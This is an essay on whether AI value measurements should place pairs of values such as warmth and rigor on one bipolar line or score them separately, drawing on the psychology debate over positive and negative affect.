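# Should AI value measurements treat values as opposing poles or independent dimensions?

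## What it means to score two values as opposites

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer many requests that have no single right answer. When someone asks whether to leave a job or wants an opinion on a business plan, the reply gives some considerations, such as caution or encouragement, more weight than others. Researchers call these considerations the model's values and have built many instruments to measure them. A common design puts two values at the ends of one line. For example, Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) places conversations on a line from warmth to rigor, so a conversation that scores closer to one end scores farther from the other. Calling two values "opposite" can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence, and whether a line suits the pair depends on which is meant.

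A model's expressed value is a consideration, such as honesty or warmth, that shows in what the model says or chooses. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) count as a value any normative consideration that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question, judging from the reply alone. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of the field, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) similarly use psychological terms to describe systematic patterns in what a model writes, without implying any experience behind the writing.

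### How researchers measure expressed values

The oldest method is the questionnaire, which psychologists used to study human values long before language models existed. Researchers now give models the same items as prompts. For example, an item may describe a person who thinks everyone in the world deserves equal treatment, and the respondent rates how closely they resemble that person. The format allows a model to agree with every item, and Ye and colleagues report that models lean toward socially desirable answers. They also report that questionnaire profiles often differ from the values models show in open conversation.

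Choice tests put two values in conflict to see which one prevails. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), which surveys this work, gives the example of a lie that would spare a friend's feelings. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenario templates for such conflicts. One describes a government plan for total data surveillance to prevent terrorism, which sets security against self-direction.

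Labelling needs no test. Huang and colleagues had a language model list the values that Claude showed in 308,210 conversations on subjective matters. The model found 3,307 distinct values, with an average of four mentions per conversation. The method's weakness is that it doesn't distinguish values that Claude gave no weight from values that never came up. *Value Faces* (2026), in which language models rate the values that people show in conversation, separates the two cases by using a scale from 1 to 5 and a separate code for values that had no occasion to appear.

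### Difference scores and sums

All three methods can produce scores on either kind of scale. A bipolar scale has a value at each end and a neutral point in the middle. A separate scale, which *A classification of response scale characteristics that affect data quality* calls unipolar, measures only one quality and runs from zero to some maximum, for example from "not important at all" to "important".

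Suppose three models each give feedback on a batch of business plans. Judges score the replies separately for warmth and rigor, from 1 (barely present) to 6 (very strong).

| | Warmth | Rigor | Difference (warmth − rigor) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Model C | 6 | 1 | 5 | 7 |

Model A points out the hole in the cash-flow forecast and leaves the writer wanting to fix it. Model B returns two lines of generic advice. Any user would notice the contrast, but a bipolar scale that measures the difference between candor and encouragement gives both models a 0, its midpoint. Only model C, which encourages the writer but misses the hole, scores away from the midpoint.

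Keeping the sum as well repairs this, because the two original scores follow from it by simple algebra:

warmth = (sum + difference) / 2

rigor = (sum − difference) / 2

For model C, that gives (7 + 5) / 2 = 6 and (7 − 5) / 2 = 1. Subtracting the scores loses information only if the researcher keeps the difference and discards the sum.

Priester and Petty (1996) note that attitude researchers have argued for separate positive and negative components at regular intervals since the 1940s. Their example is Hamlet, who longs for death and fears it. A "neutral" mark on a bipolar scale would lose most of what is interesting about his attitude. Souders and Yu (2025), in *Beyond the bipolar*, use the example of an outstanding meal that arrives 45 minutes late. The customer might report satisfaction of 9 out of 10 with the food and dissatisfaction of 8 out of 10 with the timing, where a single rating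 would land near the middle. This example is weaker because food and timing are two different objects, and a bipolar scale for each would preserve both reactions. Two strong reactions to the same object are better evidence against a bipolar scale. For that case, *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database* describes a common index, the average of the two ratings minus the absolute difference between them. Models A, B and C score 6, 1 and −1.5, so the index clearly separates "both" from "neither".

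Discarding the sum can still be reasonable, because judges may score long or fluent replies higher on everything. If this bias adds the same amount b to both scores, it cancels in the difference, since (warmth + b) − (rigor + b) = warmth − rigor, but it enters the sum twice. Zhang and colleagues use a similar correction. Their judge, a language model, scores each reply from 1 to 6 on each of ten values separately, and they then subtract each model's own mean so that a difference in style is not mistaken for a difference in values. With ten values, that step loses fairly little information. With only two, it would turn models A and B into (0, 0) and model C into (2.5, −2.5), which is effectively a bipolar scale. A single line is therefore the cleaner measure if the sum is mostly style, but if the sum is mostly warmth and rigor, the line discards what separates model A from model B.

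### What "opposite" can claim

Calling two values opposites can mean that they exclude each other by definition, so that nothing could show both. It can also mean that they compete in a given situation, where serving one requires giving up some of the other. Or it can be a statistical claim that the two correlate negatively across cases. A correlation is a number from −1 to +1 that summarises how two scores move together over a set of cases. It is +1 when the cases fall exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they fall exactly on a falling one, and 0 when a high score on one value goes with neither higher nor lower scores on the other.

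Honesty and deception come closest to excluding each other by definition, since a statement made to mislead is not honest. But this holds only for single statements. A long reply can be honest about nine things and misleading about a tenth. A reply can also be neither honest nor deceptive, such as a limerick or a table of contents, and replies like these weaken the negative correlation between the two labels. Suppose labellers find honesty in 10% of replies, deception in another 10%, and never both. Chance would predict both labels on 1% of replies, so the covariance is −0.01. Each label has a variance of 0.09, so the correlation is −0.01 / 0.09, or about −0.11. Someone who saw only that figure would call honesty and deception nearly independent, even though they never occur together in these replies.

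It also matters whose values the labels describe. Huang and colleagues found that when users express "deception", Claude tends to counter with "honesty". The same conversation then gets both labels, one for the user and one for Claude.

Candor and kindness are not mutually exclusive by definition. A supervisor can tell a student that the thesis does not work and spend two hours explaining how it could. The two values do compete in some situations, and the standard example is a white lie to a friend. If careful replies tend to be both frank and considerate while lazy ones are neither, candor and kindness will still correlate positively over a large sample, even though every white lie in it gives up candor for kindness.

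Depth and brevity are harder to classify because the answer depends on how depth is defined. If depth means length, they are opposites, like tall and short. If it means how thoroughly an explanation covers its subject, they conflict only because explaining more usually takes more words. A three-line proof can be both deep and brief, and a padded essay is neither. When one model answers one question, more depth probably does take more words. Across several models, depth and brevity could be positively correlated if the most capable model gives answers that are both deeper and shorter than the rest.

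Dictionary opposites are a poor guide to what the data will look like. In *Pleasure, displeasure, and mixed feelings*, Schimmack (2001) asked whether even pleasure and displeasure, which are opposite in meaning, exclude each other in fact, and judged the evidence up to then inconclusive. Some methods cannot test this. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) represents 385 traits inside a language model as directions between paired words, such as warm and cold, so swapping the two words only reverses the sign. The method may be good for other purposes, but it cannot show that the model represents warmth and coldness separately, because it assumes from the start that they lie on one line.

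### Separable values can still correlate

Two values that aren't opposites are not necessarily independent. Independent values are uncorrelated, so knowing the level of one doesn't help predict the level of the other. Separable values are ones that a single scale can't capture, and they may correlate quite strongly. For example, tall people tend to be heavier, but doctors still record height and weight as separate numbers.

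Stephens, Iasiello and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Measuring Mental Wellbeing in the Context of Psychological Distress*, draw the same distinction for psychological distress and mental wellbeing. They contrast "stochastic" independence, where two qualities are statistically unrelated, with "functional" independence, where some outside factor can change one without changing the other, and they argue that only the functional kind matters for deciding whether to measure both. Among 2,065 Australian adults, distress explained 38% of the variance in wellbeing (a correlation of roughly −0.6), which is a strong relation by the standards of psychology but leaves 62% unexplained. Between two assessments, 2.7% of the participants rose reliably on both measures and 4.2% fell on both, changes that a single scale with distress and wellbeing at opposite ends cannot represent.

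Their figure for people high on both at once is weaker evidence. It was 1.1%, or about 23 people, and measurement error would put a few people in that group even if the two were opposite ends of a single dimension. Stephens and colleagues also show that researchers have interpreted such counts inconsistently. One study of Canadian students took 3.4% with high distress and high wellbeing as support for two dimensions, while another study found 9% with near-average wellbeing and moderate depression and concluded in favour of one.

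Placing two values on a single line keeps the difference between their scores and discards the sum. If the two scores have the same variance v and correlate at r, the difference has variance 2v(1 − r) and the sum has variance 2v(1 + r), so the difference carries a share (1 − r)/2 of the total variation. That share is 100% at r = −1, 80% at −0.6, 50% at 0, and 25% at +0.5. A defender of bipolar scales can fairly argue that keeping 80% of the variation in one number is a reasonable trade-off.

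The r in this calculation should describe the values themselves, but researchers only have scores. Values are latent variables, meaning that researchers can't observe them directly and instead infer them from several answers that rise and fall together, much as a teacher infers mathematical ability from many separate problems. A pair of values is truly bipolar when both scores measure one latent variable in opposite directions. Yik (2007), in *Culture gender and the bipolarity of momentary affect*, defines the bipolarity of good and bad feelings this way and notes that even true bipolarity need not produce an observed correlation of −1.

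Measurement error can hide the opposition between two qualities. Random error shrinks correlations toward zero. If 70% of the variance in each score is real and the rest is noise, scores for two perfectly opposed qualities will correlate at −0.7 instead of −1. A shared response bias pushes correlations upward, and its effect can be much larger. When the bias varies across AI models as much as the quality itself does, scores for perfect opposites have a correlation of exactly 0. A weak raw correlation between warmth and rigor therefore doesn't prove that they are separable. Psychologists often report the latent correlation instead, which uses a statistical model of measurement error to estimate how the underlying qualities relate. The estimate is only as good as that model's description of the error.

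### The answer depends on what one compares

We haven't yet specified the cases behind a correlation, and for language models the choice matters a great deal. Suppose we score three conversations from each of two milder versions of models A and B. Model A's conversations get (4, 6), (5, 5) and (6, 4) for warmth and rigor, and model B's get (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1).

The correlation between warmth and rigor in these six conversations depends on how they are grouped. Within each model, every extra point of warmth comes with one point less of rigor, so the correlation is −1. But the models' averages are (5, 5) and (2, 2), so the warmer model is also the more rigorous one, and the correlation between models is +1. (With only two models it has to be +1 or −1 unless they tie, so a real study would need many more.) Pooling all six conversations, regardless of model, gives a correlation of about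 +0.54.

The difference scores are −2, 0 and +2 for each model's conversations. They capture all the variation within each model, because the two values' scores always sum to 10 for model A and 4 for model B. They don't capture the difference between the models, which lies entirely in those sums.

Such reversals are familiar in human data. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013), in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science*, borrow an example in which drinking coffee might make every individual more neurotic, even though heavy coffee drinkers are less neurotic on average because anxious people avoid it. Bakdash and Marusich (2017), in *Repeated Measures Correlation*, reanalysed a visual search experiment in which 11 people each completed four blocks of trials. Reaction time and accuracy correlated at −0.41 within people and at +0.59 between people's averages, though with so few people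 the second figure was not statistically significant. Treating all 44 blocks as unrelated gave +0.38, an analysis that Bakdash and Marusich call incorrect because blocks from one person are not independent observations. In *On dueling multi-act arithmetic*, competition made people faster but led to slightly more errors, yet within the competitive condition, slower people made more errors. *Averting the Next Credibility Crisis in Psychological Science* points out that more elaborate analyses have the same problem, because a set of dimensions that describes differences between people may fail to describe how any one person varies.

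The right comparison depends on the question. A company choosing between two models needs to know how they differ from each other, and a single axis that fits one model's conversations may hide those differences. A developer who wonders whether warmer replies will be less rigorous needs comparisons within a model, preferably between several replies to the same request. Even a strong negative correlation across one model's conversations would not answer the developer's question, because the model may be warm with bereaved users and rigorous with people who have tax problems. The two values would then correlate negatively even if they never conflicted in any single reply.

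### The argument for a single line

The best case for bipolar scales can accept nearly everything above. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Values matter when they conflict.
2. Conflict forces a priority.
3. A line with one value at each end records priority.

A bipolar scale therefore records what matters about the pair, which is how the model ranks one value against the other. Zhang and colleagues state this idea most clearly for language models. They write that a value priority is "intrinsically a relative ordering" and can be observed only when a model is forced to trade competing values off against each other. Any model can agree with every value on a list, so agreement alone doesn't show which values it puts first.

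Values surely matter when they conflict, but the argument needs the stronger claim that they matter *only* then, because otherwise a bipolar scale would miss some of what matters. Anthropic's *Values in the wild*, the company's web summary of the study by Huang and colleagues, introduces the subject with everyday conflicts, such as whether advice about a difficult boss should stress assertiveness or workplace harmony. But the contrast between models A and B shows that values also matter when they don't conflict, since a user is better off with a reply that is both warm and rigorous than with one that is neither. Huang and colleagues' data also average four values per conversation, which suggests that expressing several together is normal, though a count of labels can't show how many of those values conflicted.

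The claim that conflict forces a priority has support even from critics of bipolar measurement. In *Beyond Bipolar Conceptualizations and Measures* (1997), Cacioppo, Gardner and Berntson object that a bipolar measure of attitudes records only the net result and treats the positive and negative sides as reciprocal. Yet they also conclude that evaluations tend to move from two dimensions toward one when people deliberate about them or use them to guide behaviour. In a later article (1999), they trace this to physical limits, which incline behaviour toward a choice between approach and withdrawal but do not constrain the underlying mechanisms in the same way. This reasoning applies well to a model that must approve or decline a payment, but less well to one writing prose, because a reply can deliver bad news in one paragraph and comfort in the next.

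Value theory supports the claim that a line records priority, at least for people. In Shalom Schwartz's account, as *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* summarises it, relative importance is part of what makes something a value. A single pair, however, gives relative importance only within that pair. Suppose we add a third value, efficiency, and both models score 3 on it. Model A, at (6, 6), puts warmth and rigor above efficiency, while model B, at (1, 1), puts both below it. The warmth–rigor line misses this difference in priorities because it discards the overall level of the two scores. This is an objection to using isolated pairs but not to relative measurement as such, since a defender can reply that the remedy is to compare many values with one another.

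A model's value priorities may also not be stable enough to record. Zhang and colleagues compared ten models' value profiles from questionnaires with their profiles from concrete value conflicts. In the conflicts, benevolence and tradition gained relative priority in all ten models, and conformity lost priority in nine. They interpret this as a shift from ideals to pragmatism. But the questionnaire items are abstract as well as free of conflict, so the shift may be due as much to the concrete detail as to the forced trade-off.

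Studies that score each value separately can test the premise that values matter only when they conflict. If users notice differences between models that score high on both values and models that score low on both, that premise is wrong. Human research on mixed feelings, and on traits that psychologists once treated as opposites, bears on the same premise because it shows whether people can really be high or low on both or only appear to be because of measurement error. Forced choices between options help show whether conflict yields a consistent priority or one that changes with the wording. Experiments that strengthen one value and then measure the other test more directly whether the two compete at all. Statistical methods that derive lines or circles from many values at once can show whether one line is enough for a given pair, which bears on the premise that a line records priority.

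## Positive and negative affect: the best-studied test of opposites

Psychologists have debated since the 1950s whether happiness and sadness are opposite ends of a single dimension. Few pairs of apparent opposites have been tested as much, and researchers found several ways a pair can look less opposed than it is. They use the terms positive and negative affect, where "affect" covers feelings, moods and emotions.

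### Expecting opposites, finding independence

Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, described his own feelings as positions on lines between opposites. Everyday language and behaviour fit this view. "Happy" and "sad" are antonyms, and Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001) note in *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?* that happy people generally smile and seek company while sad people frown and withdraw. In *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect*, Barrett and Russell (1998) describe an experiment in which a neutral face seemed happy beside a sad face and sad beside a happy one. They argue that only a bipolar model can explain this.

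When researchers replaced introspection with rating scales, Vincent Nowlis and Norman Bradburn both expected to find that good and bad feelings were opposites. But as Barrett and Russell recount, both concluded from their data that the two were independent, Bradburn in a 1969 book. How happy people were did not predict how sad they were, even at the same moment.

In 1985 David Watson and Auke Tellegen reanalysed published studies of self-reported mood and kept finding the same two large dimensions. They named them Positive Affect and Negative Affect and called them "independent, uncorrelated dimensions" (quoted in LaRowe, Bohlen and Williams, 2024, *There is no happiness in positive affect*). Three years later Watson, Tellegen and Lee Anna Clark published the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a questionnaire that measures each dimension with ten adjectives. Its two scores barely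 correlated, and it became a standard instrument.

### Measurement error

Donald Green, Susan Goldman and Peter Salovey argued in a 1993 paper, *Measurement Error Masks Bipolarity in Affect Ratings*, that random error and shared response biases had hidden a real opposition between positive and negative affect.

They measured each feeling in several formats to separate the feeling from measurement error. Barrett and Russell later used the same design. Their participants rated the adjective "happy" from "not at all" to "extremely", said how far they agreed with the statement "I am happy", and rated how well similar statements described them. They answered the same kinds of questions about sadness and other unpleasant feelings.

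If the formats measure the same feeling, any disagreement among them reflects random error. Response biases can also distort scores. Someone who agrees with every statement will score high on the agree–disagree items for both happiness and sadness, but not necessarily on the adjectives. The statistical model, a confirmatory factor analysis, therefore allows errors to correlate between scales that share a format. After accounting for both kinds of error, it estimates the latent correlation between the two feelings. It can't correct for a bias that affects every format equally.

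Green and colleagues' most striking result was for happiness and sadness, which had an observed correlation of −0.25 and an estimated latent correlation of −0.84. Random error probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If it did, only about 30% of the variance in each score would reflect real differences in mood (0.25 / 0.84), which would make for a very poor scale. A shared response bias probably caused much of the gap.

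In *On the Dimensional and Hierarchical Structure of Affect*, Tellegen, Watson and Clark disagreed with the general conclusion. They accepted that happiness and sadness form a largely bipolar dimension but maintained that their own Positive and Negative Affect were relatively independent. Barrett and Russell collect three analyses that corrected the PANAS scales for measurement error and found latent correlations of −0.43, −0.44 and −0.58. These correlations are too strong for independence, but they give the claim some support because they are well short of −0.84. Correcting for error revealed an opposition between happiness and sadness that had been hidden, but it left the PANAS scales only moderately opposed.

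### The choice of words

Barrett and Russell traced the difference to the adjectives. Feelings vary in pleasantness, but they also vary in activation, which runs from sleepiness to high arousal. Combining the two gives four kinds of feeling:

| | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
|---|---|---|
| **Activated** | nervous, upset | excited, elated |
| **Deactivated** | bored, depressed | calm, serene |

True opposites differ in both pleasantness and activation, so they sit at diagonally opposite corners of a plot of the two. "Elated" is the opposite of "depressed", and "nervous" is the opposite of "calm". "Elated" and "nervous" are not true opposites because they differ in pleasantness but are both high in activation.

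Let x be pleasantness and y activation, uncorrelated and scaled to have the same variance. A scale of excited feelings then measures x + y, and a scale of nervous feelings measures −x + y. Their covariance is

cov(x + y, −x + y) = −var(x) + cov(x, y) − cov(x, y) + var(y) = var(y) − var(x) = 0

The correlation is therefore exactly zero. The two middle terms cancel, so this would hold even if x and y were correlated. Yet each scale has a perfect opposite in the same space, with a correlation of −1. The opposite of x + y is −x − y, the bored and depressed feelings, and the opposite of −x + y is x − y, the calm ones. By the same algebra, excitement and calm are uncorrelated although both are pleasant.

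Watson and Tellegen's scales come close to this case. The positive adjectives include "active", "alert", "enthusiastic" and "excited" but not "happy", "contented" or "serene". The negative ones include "afraid", "hostile" and "nervous" but not "sad" or "depressed". The selection procedure also favoured independence, because the original rule, quoted by LaRowe and colleagues, kept only adjectives that clearly related to one dimension and had almost no relation to the other.

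Barrett and Russell tested their account on 129 people in a first study and on 225 and 316 undergraduates in two more. They chose adjectives and statements that were opposite in meaning and held activation roughly constant. The latent correlation between pleasant and unpleasant feelings was −0.92 in the first study and −0.93 in both of the others. The correlation between activation and deactivation was −0.84, −0.79 and −0.73 in the three studies, so those two fit a single dimension less well.

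Better items strengthened the negative correlation more than the correction for error did. The raw correlations between pleasant and unpleasant scales already averaged −0.78 in Study 2 and −0.74 in Study 3, compared with the −0.25 that Green and colleagues had started with. In Study 2, adding a correction for shared response formats to the one for random error did not change the estimate.

Study 3 also located the PANAS scales. In a plane with independent axes, the correlation between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, so opposites are 180° apart and independent qualities 90°. Both scales lay toward activation, the positive one about 45° from pure pleasantness and the negative one about 20° from pure unpleasantness. They were therefore 180 − 45 − 20 = 115° apart, which gives a correlation of cos 115° = −0.42, close to what the corrected PANAS studies had found. *On the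 Psychometric Principles of Affect* (Carroll, Yik and colleagues, 1999) reanalysed two further data sets and found the exceptions that this account predicts: pairs of pleasant feelings with weak correlations, and pairs of opposite valence with substantial ones.

A model that spreads feelings around a circle in this way is called an affect circumplex. The data do not determine which axes to draw through it, because pleasantness and activation describe nearly the same space as the two PANAS-type dimensions. Pleasantness and activation together explained 81% and 90% of the variance in the PANAS-type dimensions, which together explained 87% and 82% of the variance in pleasantness and activation.

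Much of the apparent conflict therefore came from terminology. Watson and Tellegen used "Positive Affect" to mean energetic pleasant states, but many readers took it to mean all pleasant states, and the mistake has persisted. LaRowe and colleagues examined 57 papers that relied on Watson and Tellegen's model or on a PANAS measure, and judged that 30 (52.6%) treated the two dimensions as covering pleasant or unpleasant feelings in general. That count includes papers whose only departure from the model was using a word for a moderately activated state, such as "happy". A stricter criterion reduces it to 17 (29.8%).

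The x + y result has the same form as the problem with a judge who scores long or fluent replies higher on both warmth and rigor. Removing the shared component improved the judge's scores because that component was an error, but removing activation would lose information because activation is part of what people feel. A near-zero correlation can therefore hide a perfectly bipolar line, but whether the line is an adequate measure depends on whether the shared component matters.

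The strong latent correlations above also come entirely from antonyms, such as "happy" and "sad". Warmth and rigor are not antonyms, since the opposite of "warm" is "cold" and the opposite of "rigorous" is something like "sloppy". In this respect they are more like excitement and nervousness, so evidence that happiness and sadness are opposite ends of one dimension gives little reason to expect the same of warmth and rigor.

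### What a single line predicts

Russell and Carroll (1999), in *On the bipolarity of positive and negative affect*, argued that the correlation predicted by bipolarity depends on the response format, the time frame and the choice of items. Earlier researchers had assumed that perfect opposites should have a latent correlation near −1.

Suppose five people are at different points on a perfectly bipolar line from sad to happy. They rate sadness and happiness on separate scales where 0 means "none", so a sad person rates happiness 0 and a neutral person rates both 0.

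| Position on the line | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness rating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Sadness rating | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Even if nobody is both happy and sad and there is no measurement error, ratings of happiness and sadness can correlate at only −0.56. Happiness ratings cannot go below zero, so the mildly sad and the miserable both score zero on happiness. Plotted against each other, the two ratings therefore form an L instead of a falling diagonal.

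In a large population with a normal distribution centred on neutral, perfect opposites rated on strictly unipolar scales have a correlation of exactly −1 / (π − 1), or about −0.467. Russell and Carroll (1999) give this figure in *The Phoenix of Bipolarity*. If every rating covered the whole line, from very sad to very happy, the correlation would be −1, but that format has bipolarity built in, so it can't be used to test for it.

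Many real scales fall between these two cases because respondents disagree about what zero means. Larsen and colleagues describe an experiment in which Carroll and Russell gave people a seven-point scale from "not happy" to "happy" and asked them to label the five points in between. The participants treated this scale for one quality as bipolar. Every participant put a negative emotion such as "sad" at the lowest unlabelled point, and most put "neutral" near the middle.

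Barrett and Russell's own results fit this pattern. When participants rated their agreement with statements, the raw correlations between pleasant and unpleasant feelings were −0.86 in Study 2 and −0.82 in Study 3. When they rated adjectives on a scale starting at "not at all", the correlations were −0.66 and −0.59. Strongly disagreeing with "I am happy" may well suggest being unhappy, whereas rating an adjective "not at all" is closer to reporting that the feeling is absent.

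Time frame can matter even more. Suppose happiness and sadness are exact opposites, and one person's mood alternates daily between +3 (happy) and −3 (sad), while a calmer person's alternates between +1 and −1. Over a month, the first person averages 1.5 on happiness and 1.5 on sadness, and the second averages 0.5 on each. Across people like these, average happiness and average sadness correlate at +1, although nobody ever felt both at once. Russell and Carroll conclude that any correlation between such averages is consistent with bipolarity. The same caution applies to a language model's average warmth and rigor over thousands of conversations.

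### How much the two sides agreed

Watson and Tellegen responded to the review in *Issues in the dimensional structure of affect* (1999) and agreed on the main point. Russell and Carroll quote them as writing that "bipolarity is evident" even in uncorrected data from separate scales. Watson and Tellegen also renamed their two dimensions "positive activation" and "negative activation", which removes most of the paradox. When Russell and Carroll asked them directly, they replied that they had never argued that apparent opposites are independent.

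Russell and Carroll welcomed the answer but found it hard to reconcile with earlier papers. In 1997 Watson and Clark had written that affects of opposite valence tend to have only weak negative correlations. In 1994 Tellegen, Watson and Clark had proposed treating correlations from −1 to −0.71 as evidence of bipolarity and weaker negative correlations as evidence of independence. Watson and Tellegen now offered correlations averaging −0.61 as evidence of a bipolar dimension, but under the 1994 rule they would have counted as evidence of independence. A fixed cut-off also makes little sense if the correlation for perfect opposites can be −1 or −0.467 depending on the format.

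Some practical disagreements remained. Watson and Tellegen thought the other side exaggerated measurement error, and they defended ratings of mood over long periods. They also preferred separate scales for everyday use because these let the data "speak for themselves". Russell and Carroll answered that no format can do that. They recommended a bipolar scale for any pair already shown to be bipolar, because both the respondent and the researcher then know what each answer means. This is a good argument for bipolar scales, but it applies only after researchers have used separate scales to establish that the pair is bipolar.

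### Feelings that rise together

Cacioppo and Berntson (1994) questioned whether positive and negative evaluations lie on a single line. In *Relationship Between Attitudes and Evaluative Space*, they proposed that people evaluate things through two partly distinct processes, one sensitive to benefits and one to threats. One process may rise as the other falls, one may change alone, or both may rise together (coactivation) or fall together (coinhibition). They thought the useful question was when each of these patterns occurs.

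Coactivation makes positive and negative ratings correlate positively. Ito, Larsen and colleagues give the example of white participants, some of whom reported both strongly positive and strongly negative attitudes toward African Americans. Evidence from animals is more ambiguous. Larsen and colleagues cite rats that tasted a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine and showed the facial reactions to both "in rapid alternation". The alternation shows that both processes were active during the same few moments, but it would also occur if the animal were switching quickly between two points on a single scale from negative to positive.

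Defenders of bipolarity can accept that a person's attitude toward something may be positive and negative at the same time, because the thing can have both good and bad aspects. Happiness and sadness, however, describe the person's whole state. According to Larsen and colleagues, James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett drew this distinction and continued to hold that happiness and sadness exclude each other. The values a language model expresses are more like attitudes in this respect, because a long reply can be warm in one part and rigorous in another.

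Larsen and colleagues therefore tested happiness and sadness themselves. They used a format that Carroll and Russell had designed to be strictly unipolar. Participants first said whether they felt happy at all and, if they did, rated how happy. They then answered the same two questions about sadness. Carroll and Russell had found that 11% of people reported both feelings in this format, which is a rough baseline for how often ordinary life and error together produce such reports.

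The three studies took place around events that the researchers expected to be bittersweet: leaving a cinema after the tragicomic film *Life Is Beautiful*, moving out of a dormitory and graduating from college. Roughly half of the participants in each situation reported feeling both happy and sad, compared with few in more typical situations. Larsen and Hershfield (2021) recall that the researchers had no theory of when mixed feelings occur and looked for likely occasions. The studies are therefore good evidence about whether people can have mixed feelings, but not about how often they do.

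One objection, which Daniel Kahneman raised in 1992, is that people may switch quickly between happiness and sadness and then report both. To address it, Larsen and his collaborators later had participants hold down one button while they felt happy and another while they felt sad. In Larsen and McGraw's 2011 experiments, people watching a bittersweet film clip held both buttons down for longer than people watching a comparison clip. But in two of the studies, most participants never reported mixed feelings for even a second of a nearly 20-minute clip. The comparison clip also gave viewers fewer occasions to switch, so they may have had fewer chances to hold both buttons down by mistake.

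Another objection is that people may report what the event was like instead of how they felt. A graduate, for example, may list both the happy and sad aspects of graduating. Larsen and McGraw replied with a study of horror fans who reported happiness while watching frightening clips that contained nothing happy, which suggests that they felt the happiness themselves. However, "happy" and "afraid" are not antonyms, so the study shows that people can have mixed feelings without showing that true opposites can occur together.

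The two camps make almost the same prediction for ordinary situations, since Larsen and colleagues conclude that affective experience may typically be bipolar. Their results still matter for measurement. A single happy–sad scale would describe most people well on most days, but it would fail at graduations, where a neutral score could mean that someone felt both happy and sad or felt neither strongly.

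### A large sample and two film experiments

*A premature consensus* (Rafaeli and Revelle, 2006) reopened the question of whether happiness and sadness are opposites. In the study, 3,896 students rated their current mood on about 70 adjectives, from "not at all" to "very much". "Happy" and "sad" correlated at −0.23, and fifteen other adjectives had stronger negative correlations with "happy" than "sad" did. A factor analysis placed the adjectives in a plane, with "happy" and "sad" 120° apart and "active" and "inactive" 186° apart, almost exactly opposite. For clusters of similar adjectives, the latent correlation between happiness and sadness was only −0.36.

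These figures can't rule out bipolarity, because the sample contained few sad people. Suppose that mood is perfectly bipolar and normally distributed, with the average student one standard deviation on the happy side of neutral. About 84% of students are then happy to some degree. On strictly unipolar scales without any error, happiness and sadness would correlate at about −0.40. If only 60% of the variance in each single-word rating were real, the observed correlation would shrink to −0.24. The latent correlation would stay near −0.40, because correcting for random error does not restore the half of the mood range that each scale leaves out. Both numbers are very close to what Rafaeli and Revelle found, though this match doesn't show that mood is bipolar.

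Rafaeli and Revelle anticipated part of this objection. They argue that lopsided ratings weaken correlations without moving adjectives to the wrong place in a factor analysis, and they recovered the correct two-dimensional structure from simulated data with similar distortions. Russell and Carroll had warned, however, that routine factor analysis of strictly unipolar ratings can produce extra dimensions in a domain that is really bipolar. The 120° angle is also unusual. Remington, Fabrigar and Visser, whom Larsen and colleagues cite, analyzed several published data sets and found happiness and sadness about 170° apart.

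In the students' ratings, the words most nearly opposite to "happy" were "sleepy" and "drowsy". A plausible reason is that students waiting to begin a psychology experiment differed in mood mainly by how lively or tired they were. Rafaeli and Revelle expected the lopsidedness to diminish in people under greater stress.

Their two experiments do not rely on correlations. In each experiment, about 160 students watched one of four clips, each about nine minutes long: the liberation of Nazi concentration camps, the horror film *Halloween*, grazing animals or the comedy *Parenthood*. The sad and happy clips moved happiness and sadness in opposite directions, but the horror clip did not. In the first experiment, it left viewers less happy than the animal clip did but no sadder. In the second, it reduced sadness and tended slightly to reduce happiness too.

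Rafaeli and Revelle take this as evidence that the two feelings can change separately. But a single line from happy to sad could also explain the first result, because someone who moves from happy to neutral loses happiness without gaining sadness. The second result is harder to explain with a single line, although both averages would fall if happy viewers and sad viewers both moved toward neutral. Comparing each person's ratings before and after the clip would distinguish these possibilities better than comparing group averages.

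### Differences between people

Positive and negative affect may be closer to opposites in some people than in others. Robinson, Asad and Irvin (2023), in *Emotional Intelligence as Evaluative Activity*, cite a study that correlated each person's positive and negative affect across many occasions. The correlations ranged from −0.82 (strongly bipolar) to +0.12 (close to independent). In one of their own studies, the correlation was −0.49 among people who scored above the median on a test of emotional intelligence and −0.17 among those below it. They suggest that people with more emotional skill have clearer feelings. However, this study covered feelings at work over the previous month, and Russell and Carroll's argument about time frames makes such correlations hard to interpret.

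Ulrich Schimmack asked in a 2001 paper whether pleasure and displeasure exclude each other, and he still called the question unresolved in *The Relationship between Positive Affect and Negative Affect* (Replication Index, 2023). He thinks the two are neither opposite ends of one dimension nor independent. That is a reasonable reading of the evidence on mixed feelings, but how separate they are remains uncertain because few studies have met all the requirements for measuring it.

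### Conditions for a fair test

The debate yields a fairly demanding list of requirements, most of which carry over to the values of language models.

1. Researchers should work out in advance what a single line would predict for their format and sample. Russell and Carroll note that tests of bipolarity have rarely done this. Without it, a correlation of −0.4 could mean perfect opposition or a modest relation.

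2. The items should be true opposites, cover the full range of each quality and match on everything else. For feelings this means balancing activation. For warmth and rigor it means checking that neither scale also rewards length or enthusiasm, and testing each value against its own antonym as well as against the other value.

3. Each quality needs its own scale, with a zero that clearly means "none". Asking first whether the quality is present at all, and only then how strong it is, makes the zero harder to misread. A judge who takes "not warm" to mean "cold" has reintroduced the bipolar scale.

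4. Several formats are necessary for each quality, so that a statistical model can separate the quality from random error and from habits that belong to one format.

5. The ratings should describe a single moment, or in the case of a language model a single reply. Averages over months or over thousands of conversations answer a different question.

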